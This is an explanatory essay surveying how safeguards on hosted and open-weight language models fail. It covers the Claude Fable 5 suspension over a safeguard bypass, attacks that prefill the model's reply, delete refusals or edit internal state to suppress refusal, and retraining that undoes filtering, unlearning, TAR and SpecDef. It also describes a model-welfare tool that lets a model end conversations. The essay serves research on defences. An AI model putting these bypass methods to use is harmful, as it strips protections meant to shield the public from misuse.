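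False alarms limit how harshly a provider can treat its users. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05 percent of requests. If every flag were a mistake, a harmless user would trigger one about once every 2,000 requests. A rule that closed accounts after three flags would then shut out the average harmless user after about 6,000 requests, unless old flags expired or a person reviewed them.

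In all these studies Anthropic was testing its own product. The British government's AI Security Institute tests systems from several companies, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Finding one now takes longer for some systems. An expert using a publicly known weakness needed ten minutes to get past one leading system's protection against biological misuse. Another system, tested six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute cautions that getting a model to comply doesn't show that its information is accurate or that a novice could use it.

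Protection also varies widely between subjects. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that getting past a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. But UK AISI notes that less well-defended hosted systems could be compromised about as quickly as open-weight ones. It found almost no link between a model's capability and how well it resists attack, and attributes most of the difference in resistance to how much effort companies put into their defences. Hosting makes the stronger defences possible, but many providers haven't built them for every subject.

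### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off for everyone three days later, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version for selected partners with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government had ordered the company, on national security grounds, to cut off all foreign nationals. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but had not itself decided that the model was too dangerous.

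The order restricted only some users, but all of them, including Americans, lost access because, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality.

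The shutdown ended existing Fable 5 sessions with an error, and new sessions used other models, according to the Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (AM.ee, 2026).

It's less clear that the shutdown kept anything secret. The method came from researchers at Amazon, who prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to other models, and all of them could do it, including much weaker ones. Anthropic argued that such a narrow finding didn't justify a recall, and that applying this standard everywhere would essentially stop new releases.

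Anthropic also repaired the safeguard by training a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the session stays open. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. As MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, the Department of Commerce then lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

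Anthropic doesn't expect any of its safeguards to be perfect. In its June statement, the company predicted that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and described a strategy of making attacks require substantial resources and shutting down successful ones quickly. It keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attacks. This strategy requires the provider to see an attack and change the system afterwards. A provider can do neither with copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

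### Models that end conversations themselves

In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending a conversation on its own. A tool here is a command described in the model's context, which the surrounding software carries out when the model writes it. Under the instructions that Ensign and colleagues reproduce, the model may use it only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user. It must give a warning first, and must never use the tool when someone may be at risk of suicide or violence.

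Ensign and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, describe the tool as a way to protect the model's welfare, not to withhold content. They say it is very uncertain whether language models have interests that matter morally. If they do, a model that has to keep responding to an abusive user is in a situation people wouldn't accept for themselves, and letting it leave would extend ordinary ideas of consent to it. They also suggest that studying when models leave could reveal preferences that developers didn't intend to train.

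Claude's tool closes one conversation. Auren, a subscription app built on Claude, has a tool that can block the user for a chosen period or permanently. In the formula, Claude's tool only adds to t, while a permanent block also prevents the next session.

Ensign and colleagues tested how often three open-weight models would leave a conversation if they could. They gave the models real conversations between people and other chatbots, and offered an exit in three ways: a tool, an agreed phrase the model could write, and a question asking whether it wanted to leave. The models left between 0.28 and 32 percent of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. The researchers think these figures are too high, partly because the transcripts contained another model's replies, which made leaving more likely. Their corrected range is 0.06 to 7 percent.

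They also estimated how often a model would leave a conversation in which it wouldn't have refused, and got 0 to 13 percent before those corrections. They couldn't observe this directly for the tool and the phrase, because a model that leaves may write nothing else. So they measured the chance of leaving and the chance of not refusing separately, and multiplied the two.

In a separate test with specially written prompts, jailbreaks made two small models refuse less often but tended to make them leave more often. The estimated rate of leaving without refusing was normally 0 to 2 percent, but it reached 34 percent with some jailbreaks. An exit might therefore stop some attempts that the model fails to refuse, if software acts on it.

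On a laptop, the user chooses the software that runs the model. The exit signal is only text that the model writes. If the program doesn't recognise it as a command, the text appears on the screen like any other reply, and the user can type the next question. The user can also leave the exit command out of the system prompt, so that the model has no command to write. The special marker that ends an ordinary reply also depends on software, since generation stops there only because the program stops it. A device that prevents its owner from changing the program could enforce the exit, but an ordinary laptop doesn't prevent such changes. At most, the exit signal stays in the context and makes further refusals more likely until the user deletes it.

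## What control of the context adds to persistence

A user who runs the model on a laptop controls the software that assembles the context. Deleting an exit signal is a minor use of that control. The user can remove any part of the context, add to it, or write replies that the model then processes as its own. Under Premise 3, the user has both unlimited attempts and control of the context, and the control matters more.

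Suppose a request starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and each refusal left in the context halves the chance for the next attempt. A user who keeps asking then has only about a two-in-a-thousand chance of ever succeeding. A user who deletes each refusal before asking again keeps the chance at one in a thousand per attempt, and has an even chance of success after about 693 attempts. Opening new conversations on a hosted service has the same effect, but the provider can count those conversations.

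### Five kinds of access

Every safeguard relies on the user lacking some kind of access to the model. The table lists five kinds of access, ordered roughly by how far they reach into the model.

| Kind of access | Safeguards that assume the user lacks it |
|---|---|
| Asking without limit | Message limits, ended sessions, closed accounts |
| Writing the whole context, including the model's side | System prompts, and refusal training that works mainly through the start of a reply |
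| Choosing how tokens are sampled | Refusals that are merely likely, and software that picks the best-behaved of several replies |
| Reading and editing internal state | Detectors that use the model's own calculations, and refusal training |
| Changing the weights | Any behaviour that training put there |

A visitor to a chatbot website can usually only send prompts, up to a limit. Someone who controls sampling can also make unlikely tokens more likely, or generate many replies and read them all. Wolf and colleagues studied a defence that shows only the best-behaved reply, but it offers no protection if the user can see the others.

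A model's internal state is the large set of numbers it computes from its weights and the context to produce each new token. The small detector in Anthropic's newest classifier system reads these numbers. Anyone who runs a model can also read them, and can edit them during the calculation without changing the weights.

Hosted services sometimes let customers do more than send prompts. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Anthropic let its customers write the beginning of Claude's reply. Some providers also let customers retrain a model on the provider's machines, and Casper and colleagues note that several studies of weakened safeguards used such services. But a provider can monitor how customers use these features and can withdraw them.

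### Why the first words matter

To see what refusal training changes in a model, Qi and colleagues compared two small open-weight models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with their versions from before that training. They measured how differently the two versions of each model predicted each token in a set of prewritten harmful replies. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

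The refusals were also uniform. Given 330 harmful requests, the trained Llama model began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The version without that training, which had learned only from ordinary text, gave harmful replies to about 69 percent of the requests. When the researchers began its replies with a short refusal, that fell to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the wording. Because even this version usually continued a refusal once it was started, training can make a model look safe just by making such openings likely.

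The weakness shows up when the probability of a harmful reply is split into two parts:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Training can make a full response very unlikely by lowering the probability of its opening, even if it barely changes the probability of the rest. For example, if the opening has a probability of 1/1,000 and the rest has a probability of 1/2 given that opening, a user who only sends the request needs 2,000 attempts on average. A user who writes the opening into the model's response needs two on average, because only the 1/2 still applies.

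Qi and colleagues found this pattern in practice. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful opening, the trained models' share of harmful replies rose from almost none to more than half. Changing only how tokens were sampled also got harmful replies from the Llama model for about 55 percent of requests. A refusal rate measured only by asking is therefore a poor guide to what a model will withhold from a user who can write the model's side of the conversation or control the sampling.

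The researchers trace the problem to the training examples. People who write example replies don't naturally start to help and then refuse halfway through. When training instead uses ratings of the model's own replies, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to correct what follows. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that once a refusal has begun, the model already assigns high probability to the remaining words and learns little from them. The paper also argues that harmful text in the middle of a reply can have the same effect as a harmful opening. If so, protecting only the first words wouldn't be enough.

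### Training refusal to go deeper

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by training the Llama model on artificial examples in which a harmful reply breaks off and turns into a refusal. When they supplied harmful openings after this training, the share of harmful replies fell from between 42 and 57 percent to between 3 and 5 percent. When they exploited the sampling weakness, the share fell from 55 to 11 percent. The model remained almost as good at ordinary tasks, but people could still undo the training by retraining it on harmful examples.

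This is a large improvement against a user who can make only a few attempts. For a user with no limit, lowering the success rate from 57 to 4.5 percent raises the average number of attempts needed from about two to about 22, assuming every request has the same chance of success and attempts are independent.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) later tested such training with much longer openings in *Any-Depth Alignment*, and found that deeper training moves the point of failure further into the reply. After a harmful opening of 500 tokens, a version of Gemma 2 9B with the deeper training refused between 47 and 61 percent of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version almost never refused. Even Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model that the researchers consider strongly trained in this respect, refused less than a quarter of the time after an opening of 100 tokens.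 The researchers counted a refusal only if certain phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, so they may have missed refusals that came later or used other words.

The deeper behaviour was also fragile. In the Gemma model, a short round of retraining on harmless instructions cut the refusal rate after a 100-token opening from 90 to 10 percent. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes a way to restore refusals that retraining has weakened. The method did substantially better than earlier ones, but 44.5 percent of attempts with a supplied opening still succeeded.

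*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a newer method that, across three models, suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies about three times as strongly as a standard training method. The advantage was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens. The models were also less likely to produce unsafe replies when the opening words were supplied for them. Deeper training has therefore kept improving since 2024, but stronger suppression still only makes unsafe text less likely.

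Zhang and colleagues got much better results with a check that runs alongside the model. At intervals, their software uses a small classifier on the model's internal state to determine whether to stop the reply. The check stopped nearly all harmful replies, even after openings of 2,500 tokens, and rarely interrupted harmless work. The internal state evidently clearly indicates that the text is harmful even while the model continues to write it. But they say the method can't guarantee safety where the end user controls the software. It would suit the hospital's server, where staff can't switch it off.

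### Three models under changes that need no retraining

Much research on protecting open-weight models concerns people who retrain them. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an evaluation for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested what happens when the user leaves the weights alone. It covers three models:

- Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model.
- SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into the main phase of training instead of adding it only afterwards.
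- Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a "self-destructive" safeguard, a kind meant to ruin the model's general abilities if someone retrains it for harmful purposes.

Zhang and colleagues made two kinds of change. In one, they wrote a malicious system prompt and the beginning of the model's reply. In the other, they edited the model's internal state to suppress refusal. They cite Arditi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that refusal depends on a small part of that state.

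They then measured how often the models gave harmful responses on standard safety tests. The rates rose substantially, and the abstract mentions no safeguard that held. They conclude that safeguards designed to resist harmful retraining still fail easily against these changes, which take fewer resources than retraining.

The result isn't surprising for the self-destructive safeguard, because retraining triggers it and this user does none. It is more worrying for SafeLM, because one might expect building safety in from the start to leave less harmful behaviour for an altered context to bring out. However, all three models are small, and there is only one for each approach, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a safeguard from that of the model it protects. The researchers also used the system prompt and the supplied opening together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

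Harmful responses from models this small may also be of little use, and editing internal state can damage the models' abilities further. The *TamperBench* framework compares 21 open-weight models under changes to their weights and internal state, measuring both usefulness and safety.

### Whether a model could detect the change

A defender might object that people can train a model to recognise when someone else has written its side of the conversation, and to refuse in that case. Some models can already do part of this.

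In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell that someone has inserted text into their side of a conversation. They used harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games. When a model answered a question consistently, they inserted text arguing for the opposite answer, then asked the model whether anyone had inserted text. Claude Opus 4.5 reported 9 to 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms. With more help, it detected 95 percent of insertions into its reasoning.

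Across all the models, there was almost no correlation between how well a model detected inserted text and how often it resisted it. When the researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4.5's answer, the model identified the text as foreign but still went along with it in 28 percent of cases. In another 12 percent, it returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion.

Models also rarely mentioned alterations unprompted. When Wang and colleagues simply asked them to continue altered conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, both hosted models, ever pointed out the change. Detection sometimes depended on superficial clues, such as differences in style or hidden formatting marks left by the testing software. A user who controls the context can change these.

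There is also some evidence that open-weight models can detect when someone else has started their reply. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on several topics. In one test, they asked it to think of a food and began its reply with a sentence about haggis. In five topics where short openings worked well for the test, the model gave a probability of 56 to 99 percent that someone else had started its reply. The researchers suggest that this ability could become a defence against supplied openings. But when they edited the model's internal record of the question to match the opening, the probability fell below 1 percent in four topics and to 16 percent in the fifth.

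They also found that models predict the next token more confidently when continuing their own text, which is a less direct sign of recognition. This effect grew with model size and was almost absent at around two billion parameters. The two kinds of recognition work through different mechanisms, so the ability to report an insertion may not depend on size in the same way. If it does, it will be weakest in the models easiest to run on a laptop.

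Models can sometimes recover from edits to their internal state as well. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used such edits to push models off topic. Llama 3.3 70B openly corrected itself in 3.8 percent of cases while the edits continued, and smaller models did so less often. When the researchers disabled 26 features of the 70B model's internal state, it made repeated attempts at an answer 25 percent less often.

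Training can make a model far more reliable at detecting edits to its internal state without making it safer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report such edits, and the best one detected 95.5 percent of them with no false alarms. All five models they tested for resistance to the edits became easier to push towards wrong answers. One of them, Qwen 2.5 32B, also began complying with 23 percent of harmful requests without any edits, up from 1 percent before the training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa think reporting an edit does nothing to counteract its effect on the model's later words, and they blame the extra training for weakening refusal.

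A better method might make a model refuse when it detects an altered context, but refusing every altered context would cause problems for ordinary users, who shorten long conversations, correct a model's mistakes, and continue work that another model began. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, warning models about possible insertions increased both detection and false alarms.

A local user can also keep trying. If a model refused 99 percent of altered contexts, and attempts were independent, the user would have a 50 percent chance of success within 69 attempts. Only completely reliable detection would defeat retries, and even that would be stored in the weights, which the user can alter.

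## Knowledge removed from the model, and resistance to putting it back

Asking repeatedly and rewriting the context help a user only if the model can produce the content. Premise 1, that it can, holds for most subjects because developers train models on an enormous range of text. A developer can try to make the premise false for one subject by keeping that subject out of the training data or by removing it from the model afterwards. If this works, a user will get only guesses, however many times they ask.

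However, anyone who has the weights can train the model on the missing subject, so the protection depends on how difficult that training is.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data makes a model resist such retraining. Most of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models, or at the British government's AI Security Institute. They tested filtering on biology related to biological weapons, using facts harmless in themselves as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

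Their filter works in two stages. First, a simple program searched all the training data for key terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model had listed from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 92 percent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look and were kept. The rest went to a classifier trained on about 198,000 documents to tell the unwanted biology from ordinary biology and other text. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train a model.

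For their strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged. This cut 8.4 percent of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4 percent from a shorter final phase. Many of these documents must have been harmless, since an article on hospital hygiene could easily mention pathogens twice. In a milder version, they used the classifier in the final phase and removed only about 5 percent of its documents.

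Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers trained the filtered models on some documents twice to make up for the ones removed. They also trained an otherwise identical model on unfiltered text for comparison.

It was difficult to measure what the models didn't know. The researchers found that always picking the longest of the four answers to each question scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, a public test of this kind of biology. They therefore dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which they showed the model each option separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to each. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than random guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but safeguards added after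 training lowered the score further.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on the same 24,453 documents, going through them twice. This took about 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights after the model reads a batch of text) and 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and held out more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. They saw no loss of ability in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

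These models are weak by current standards, and the researchers stopped training them once they scored 50 percent on the original biology test. More capable models might need less text to relearn a subject, or might infer what a filter removed by reading the text that remains.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) offers some evidence that model size helps the defender. Rathi and Radford used medicine as their test subject and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability just as much, with less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. The effect grew with model size over a range of about a hundredfold. For the largest models, they report a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning roughly that a filtered model was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of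 the computing. This figure measures how little the filtered model learned, and someone who retrained it on medical text might close the gap much faster.

Results outside these two studies are mixed. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology in more than one study, but Wallace and colleagues found a filter ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. It's hard to tell why, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering.

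### Facts, habits and skills

Filtering training data has worked much less well against bad behaviour than against knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. Those models didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. Other researchers had found that such filtering sometimes made models easier to manipulate with prompts, and suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

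O'Brien and colleagues think this explanation applies only to behaviour. A scientific fact is precise, and a model can learn it only from the small share of documents that contain it, whereas it can learn to be rude or to comply with a request without any particular document. By this reasoning, the developer could keep the hardware shop's assistant ignorant of lock-picking by removing manuals and hobbyists' forums from its training data. But filtering would not stop the assistant from discussing rival shops, because the customer can name one.

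There is some evidence that filtering doesn't weaken this kind of training. Rathi and Radford found that they could still train their filtered models to behave as intended on medical questions, even though the models had much less medical knowledge.

Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that removing a whole field of science or engineering gives more lasting protection than removing a niche topic within one. Perhaps a capable model can reconstruct the niche topic from the neighbouring material. For example, a model that has read how a padlock's pins and springs work may be able to figure out how to open one, even if it has never read a lock-picking guide.

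It is still unclear whether filtering works for skills such as finding flaws in software. Casper and colleagues list hacking and defending computers as an open problem because the harmful ability overlaps so much with the useful one. A programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and a bug report that helps someone repair a program can also help an attacker. Filtering out bug reports, security notices and discussions of faulty code would make the model worse at ordinary programming, but filtering out only explicit instructions for attacks would leave most of the skill in place.

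Much weaker models could also write the exploit behind the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which suggests that such abilities come with general programming skill. A developer can publish a model that knows little virology and still attract plenty of users, but few people would want a programming assistant that can't find bugs. Premise 1 will probably remain true for such skills.

### Material the user supplies

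Filtering affects only the weights, but Premise 1 also covers content in the context. To measure how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the context.

This gap is real but easy to overstate. A user who already has the abstract can read it without the model's help. If the model finds the text with a search tool, the user could have searched for it too, so O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little in such cases.

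A harder case is a user who has hundreds of papers and doesn't know which ones matter or how they fit together. A model with knowledge of the field could select the relevant papers, notice mistakes and fill in steps that the papers leave out. A model without that knowledge might do this badly, just as people without training search the scientific literature less effectively than experts. Casper and colleagues find this plausible, but know of no direct test in large models. How much filtering protects against a user with access to a good library depends largely on whether they are right.

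Circuit breaking is a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its internal state when it reads text on a forbidden subject. Models with this training resisted answering even when given the abstract, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection of any version O'Brien and colleagues tested. But when they retrained the models and also supplied the abstracts, every defence failed. Casper and colleagues say researchers still have no safeguard that both protects against supplied material and withstands tampering.

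On a hosted service, the same gap can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could serve all its users with one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive material only for those it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. On a laptop, the user decides what to connect, so the model can be kept ignorant only if the user can't get the material.

### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

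Filtering has to happen before training, and a developer may not discover that the filter missed something until the end of a long and expensive training run. Unlearning is attractive because it is applied to a finished model.

A typical method trains the model further on two collections of text, one on the subject to be forgotten and one on everything else. This training makes the model perform badly on the first collection while changing its behaviour on the second as little as possible. Circuit breaking does this with the model's internal state, scrambling it for harmful text and keeping it the same for harmless text.

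But a model can fail a test on a subject without having lost the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues showed this by retraining models on general text unrelated to biology. The models protected by circuit breaking soon began answering the biology questions again. The new text couldn't have taught them the answers, so they must have still had the knowledge. The filtered models' scores on the same questions didn't change.

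This fits a finding by Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, that further training rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" around them. Unlearning of this kind leaves the knowledge in the model but makes it harder to reach. Later training disturbs the wrapper, and the knowledge becomes usable again.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors, some subtle and some blatant, and added the results to the last phase of training. If this had worked, an attacker would have had to correct the false facts as well as supply the true ones. The false papers slowed relearning slightly at best, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology taught the models enough vocabulary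 to guess better. They also think that thousands of unconnected errors don't form a coherent false belief.

Casper and colleagues report that outsiders have consistently undone the leading unlearning methods within dozens of retraining steps. They leave open the possibility that no method applied after training can deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

### Training against a simulated attacker

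In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates attacks on the model before the developer releases it. During training, the software repeatedly retrains a temporary copy of the model as an attacker would and measures how much of the unwanted ability returns. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same retraining would restore less of it. The training also aims to preserve the model's general abilities. Researchers call this approach meta-learning because the model is learning how to respond to later training.

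Developers can train a model only against the attacks they think of. Casper and colleagues note that TAR and similar methods each train against a narrow class of tampering, and suggest that training against a wider variety might help.

Two later studies of TAR found that it resisted retraining poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison for these reasons and because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run.

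Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, compared eleven models, including one with TAR, during 500 steps of hostile retraining. They calculated a score from two quantities at each point t in the retraining:

score = average over t of safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average result on three general tests. The score multiplies the two, so a model can't score well by losing its general abilities. Measuring throughout the attack also distinguishes a safeguard that fails at step 50 from one that lasts until step 400.

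The TAR model came last, with a score of 0.145 in the results table (the paper's text gives 0.161). An undefended model from the same family scored 0.316. The TAR model's average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was 0.144. Random guessing on four-option questions would give a safety of 0.75, so 0.917 suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer.

The best of the three defences in the comparison scored 0.321, barely above the undefended model. Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions per test, so that difference means very little. A small Microsoft model with no special defence scored highest. The researchers suggest that its carefully prepared training text may be the reason, which would fit the results on filtering, but they didn't test this.

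Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested ten earlier defences under retraining of varying intensity. They counted the steps until a model scored above 60 percent on WMDP-Bio. The table gives their results for the most intense retraining.

| Model | Score before retraining | Steps to pass 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with no defence | 48 percent | 10 |
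| Eight unlearning and related methods | 20 to 34 percent | 20 to 63 |
| TAR | 29 percent | 66 |
| Strictly filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues | 41 percent | 126 |

Retraining defeated all of the defences, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers retrained the model. Under slightly gentler retraining, the filtered model had reached only 48 percent after 510 steps. Under the gentlest retraining, the TAR model had hardly improved after 510 steps. A developer who tests only one kind of retraining could honestly report strong resistance that another kind would overcome.

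### TamperBench

The tests so far mostly concern knowledge, but *TamperBench* measures whether models keep refusing harmful requests after tampering. Its results therefore don't apply directly to filtered models. The 21 open-weight models in its main comparison come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have up to about 8 billion weights. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with a built-in defence.

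Eight of the nine kinds of tampering change the weights. Two of these use harmless training data, as a company might when adapting a model to its business, and six use harmful data. The ninth edits the model's internal state while it runs.

An automatic grader scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers also tested general knowledge and counted a result only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score, because a badly damaged model may comply with every request after losing most of its knowledge. When they dropped this condition, one model's general knowledge score fell from 59 to 18 percent while it appeared to become more harmful. For each combination of model and tampering method, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that met the condition.

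Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one kind of tampering. One form of retraining on harmful data did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models. Retraining on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a company could accidentally remove a safeguard.

Two of the built-in defences, TAR and CRL, did somewhat better than the rest. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but even before tampering the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on general knowledge, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers, so few people would want to use the model. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, kept general ability intact and reduced average harmfulness after harmless retraining from 0.35 to 0.26, but on average it made no difference against deliberate attacks. A developer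 worried about harmless retraining accidentally weakening the safeguards might therefore choose CRL.

The researchers themselves also applied seven defences to three models, and found none that withstood the full set of attacks without making the model much less useful. They then tuned two of the defences against a much weaker attack. One, Booster, reduced Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for both defences on every model. Defences can evidently block a weak attack, but someone who has started retraining a model has little reason to stop early.

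Preliminary tests on two larger models gave no sign that size makes refusals harder to remove. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 0.93 after harmful retraining, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

### A limit on slowing down retraining

Many of these defences share the aim of making retraining slow. Rosati and colleagues examine mathematically how far this can go.

Retraining searches for weights that produce smaller errors on the new text. At each step, the software calculates which way is downhill and moves the weights a little in that direction. If the slope changes sharply from place to place, a large move overshoots, so the software has to take smaller steps. The number L measures how sharply the slope can change. In a favourable case, where the error surface is a smooth bowl, the best method of this type is guaranteed to come within a margin ε of the lowest error after

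k ≥ √(2Ld²/ε) − 1

steps, where d is the distance between the starting weights and the best ones. If L becomes four times larger, the number of steps roughly doubles.

Increasing d instead would be difficult because trained models already start close to the weights that new tasks need. Dead ends that would trap the search are rare in large networks and very hard to construct. Rosati and colleagues conclude that raising L is the option worth pursuing.

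SpecDef is a defence that makes a model resist retraining. A model's weights are arranged in matrices, and each matrix stretches some of the numbers that pass through it. SpecDef greatly increases the stretching in a few places and cancels it immediately afterwards. The model's output stays the same, but the slopes that retraining follows become so steep that ordinary retraining wrecks the model before it learns anything. At sufficient strength, SpecDef worked against all the ordinary retraining tested, and applying it to a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds. It also blocks harmless retraining, which is one of the main reasons people want open weights.

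They then prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo it. The proof assumes that the data have a limited size and that the parts of the network between the matrices don't greatly amplify what passes through them. Under these assumptions, only a change to the weight matrices can raise L without limit. If the largest stretching factor is M, an attacker can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

by making the model about k times as large.

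This favours the attacker. When M is one million, a model twice as large reduces the factor to 1,000, and a model six times as large reduces it to 10. If the defender raises M a million-fold, to one trillion, the attacker needs a model twelve times as large to reduce the factor to 10, which is only double the size needed before.

Rosati and colleagues confirmed this on a small model with 360 million weights. To undo the strongest version of SpecDef, they had to make the protected model about ten times larger. Memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Many gaming computers have enough memory for that, but making a model with hundreds of billions of weights ten times larger could be too expensive for all but well-funded groups.

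The result applies only to attackers skilled enough to recognise and reverse the defence, so SpecDef could still prevent people from removing safeguards by accident. It doesn't cover attackers who can afford to train their own model, or those who change a model's context or internal state without retraining it. It also doesn't rule out defences that work without slowing training, and the researchers suggest looking at encryption and hardware that checks what it runs.

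The result also seems to apply only partly to data filtering. The attack restores the normal speed of retraining but doesn't supply any facts, so a person who wants to teach a filtered model a missing subject still needs text on that subject.

### What it costs to put knowledge back

In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a November 2025 talk, Casper (2025) said that the best safeguards developers add after the main phase of training resist "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps of hostile retraining. He said that curating the training data improves on that resistance about tenfold. The published summary of the talk applies the first figure to current techniques in general, but Casper gave it only for safeguards added after the main phase of training.

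The first figure agrees well with the papers. Casper and colleagues put the best result in tests by outsiders at several hundred steps, and the most intense retraining by Rosati and colleagues defeated every defence added after training within 66 steps.

The tenfold figure is less certain. It comes from the study by O'Brien and colleagues, of which Casper was a lead author, and their own tests support it. In the tests by Rosati and colleagues, the filtered model lasted 126 steps, about twice as long as TAR and six times as long as the weakest unlearning method. The two studies aren't directly comparable. Rosati and colleagues stopped at a score of 60 percent and appear to have used the original WMDP-Bio questions, many of which a model can guess, while O'Brien and colleagues removed the ones that were easiest to guess. The defences added after training were also applied to a different, more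 capable model. Filtering did better in both studies, but how much better is uncertain.

Even 10,000 steps cost little. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

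The researchers see the cost of the training text as a more promising obstacle to retraining. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the researchers estimate that a good collection for retraining could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. They had such a collection ready when they attacked their own models, but a real attacker might not. Text on truly dangerous methods should be even harder to assemble, although nobody knows how good it would have to be.

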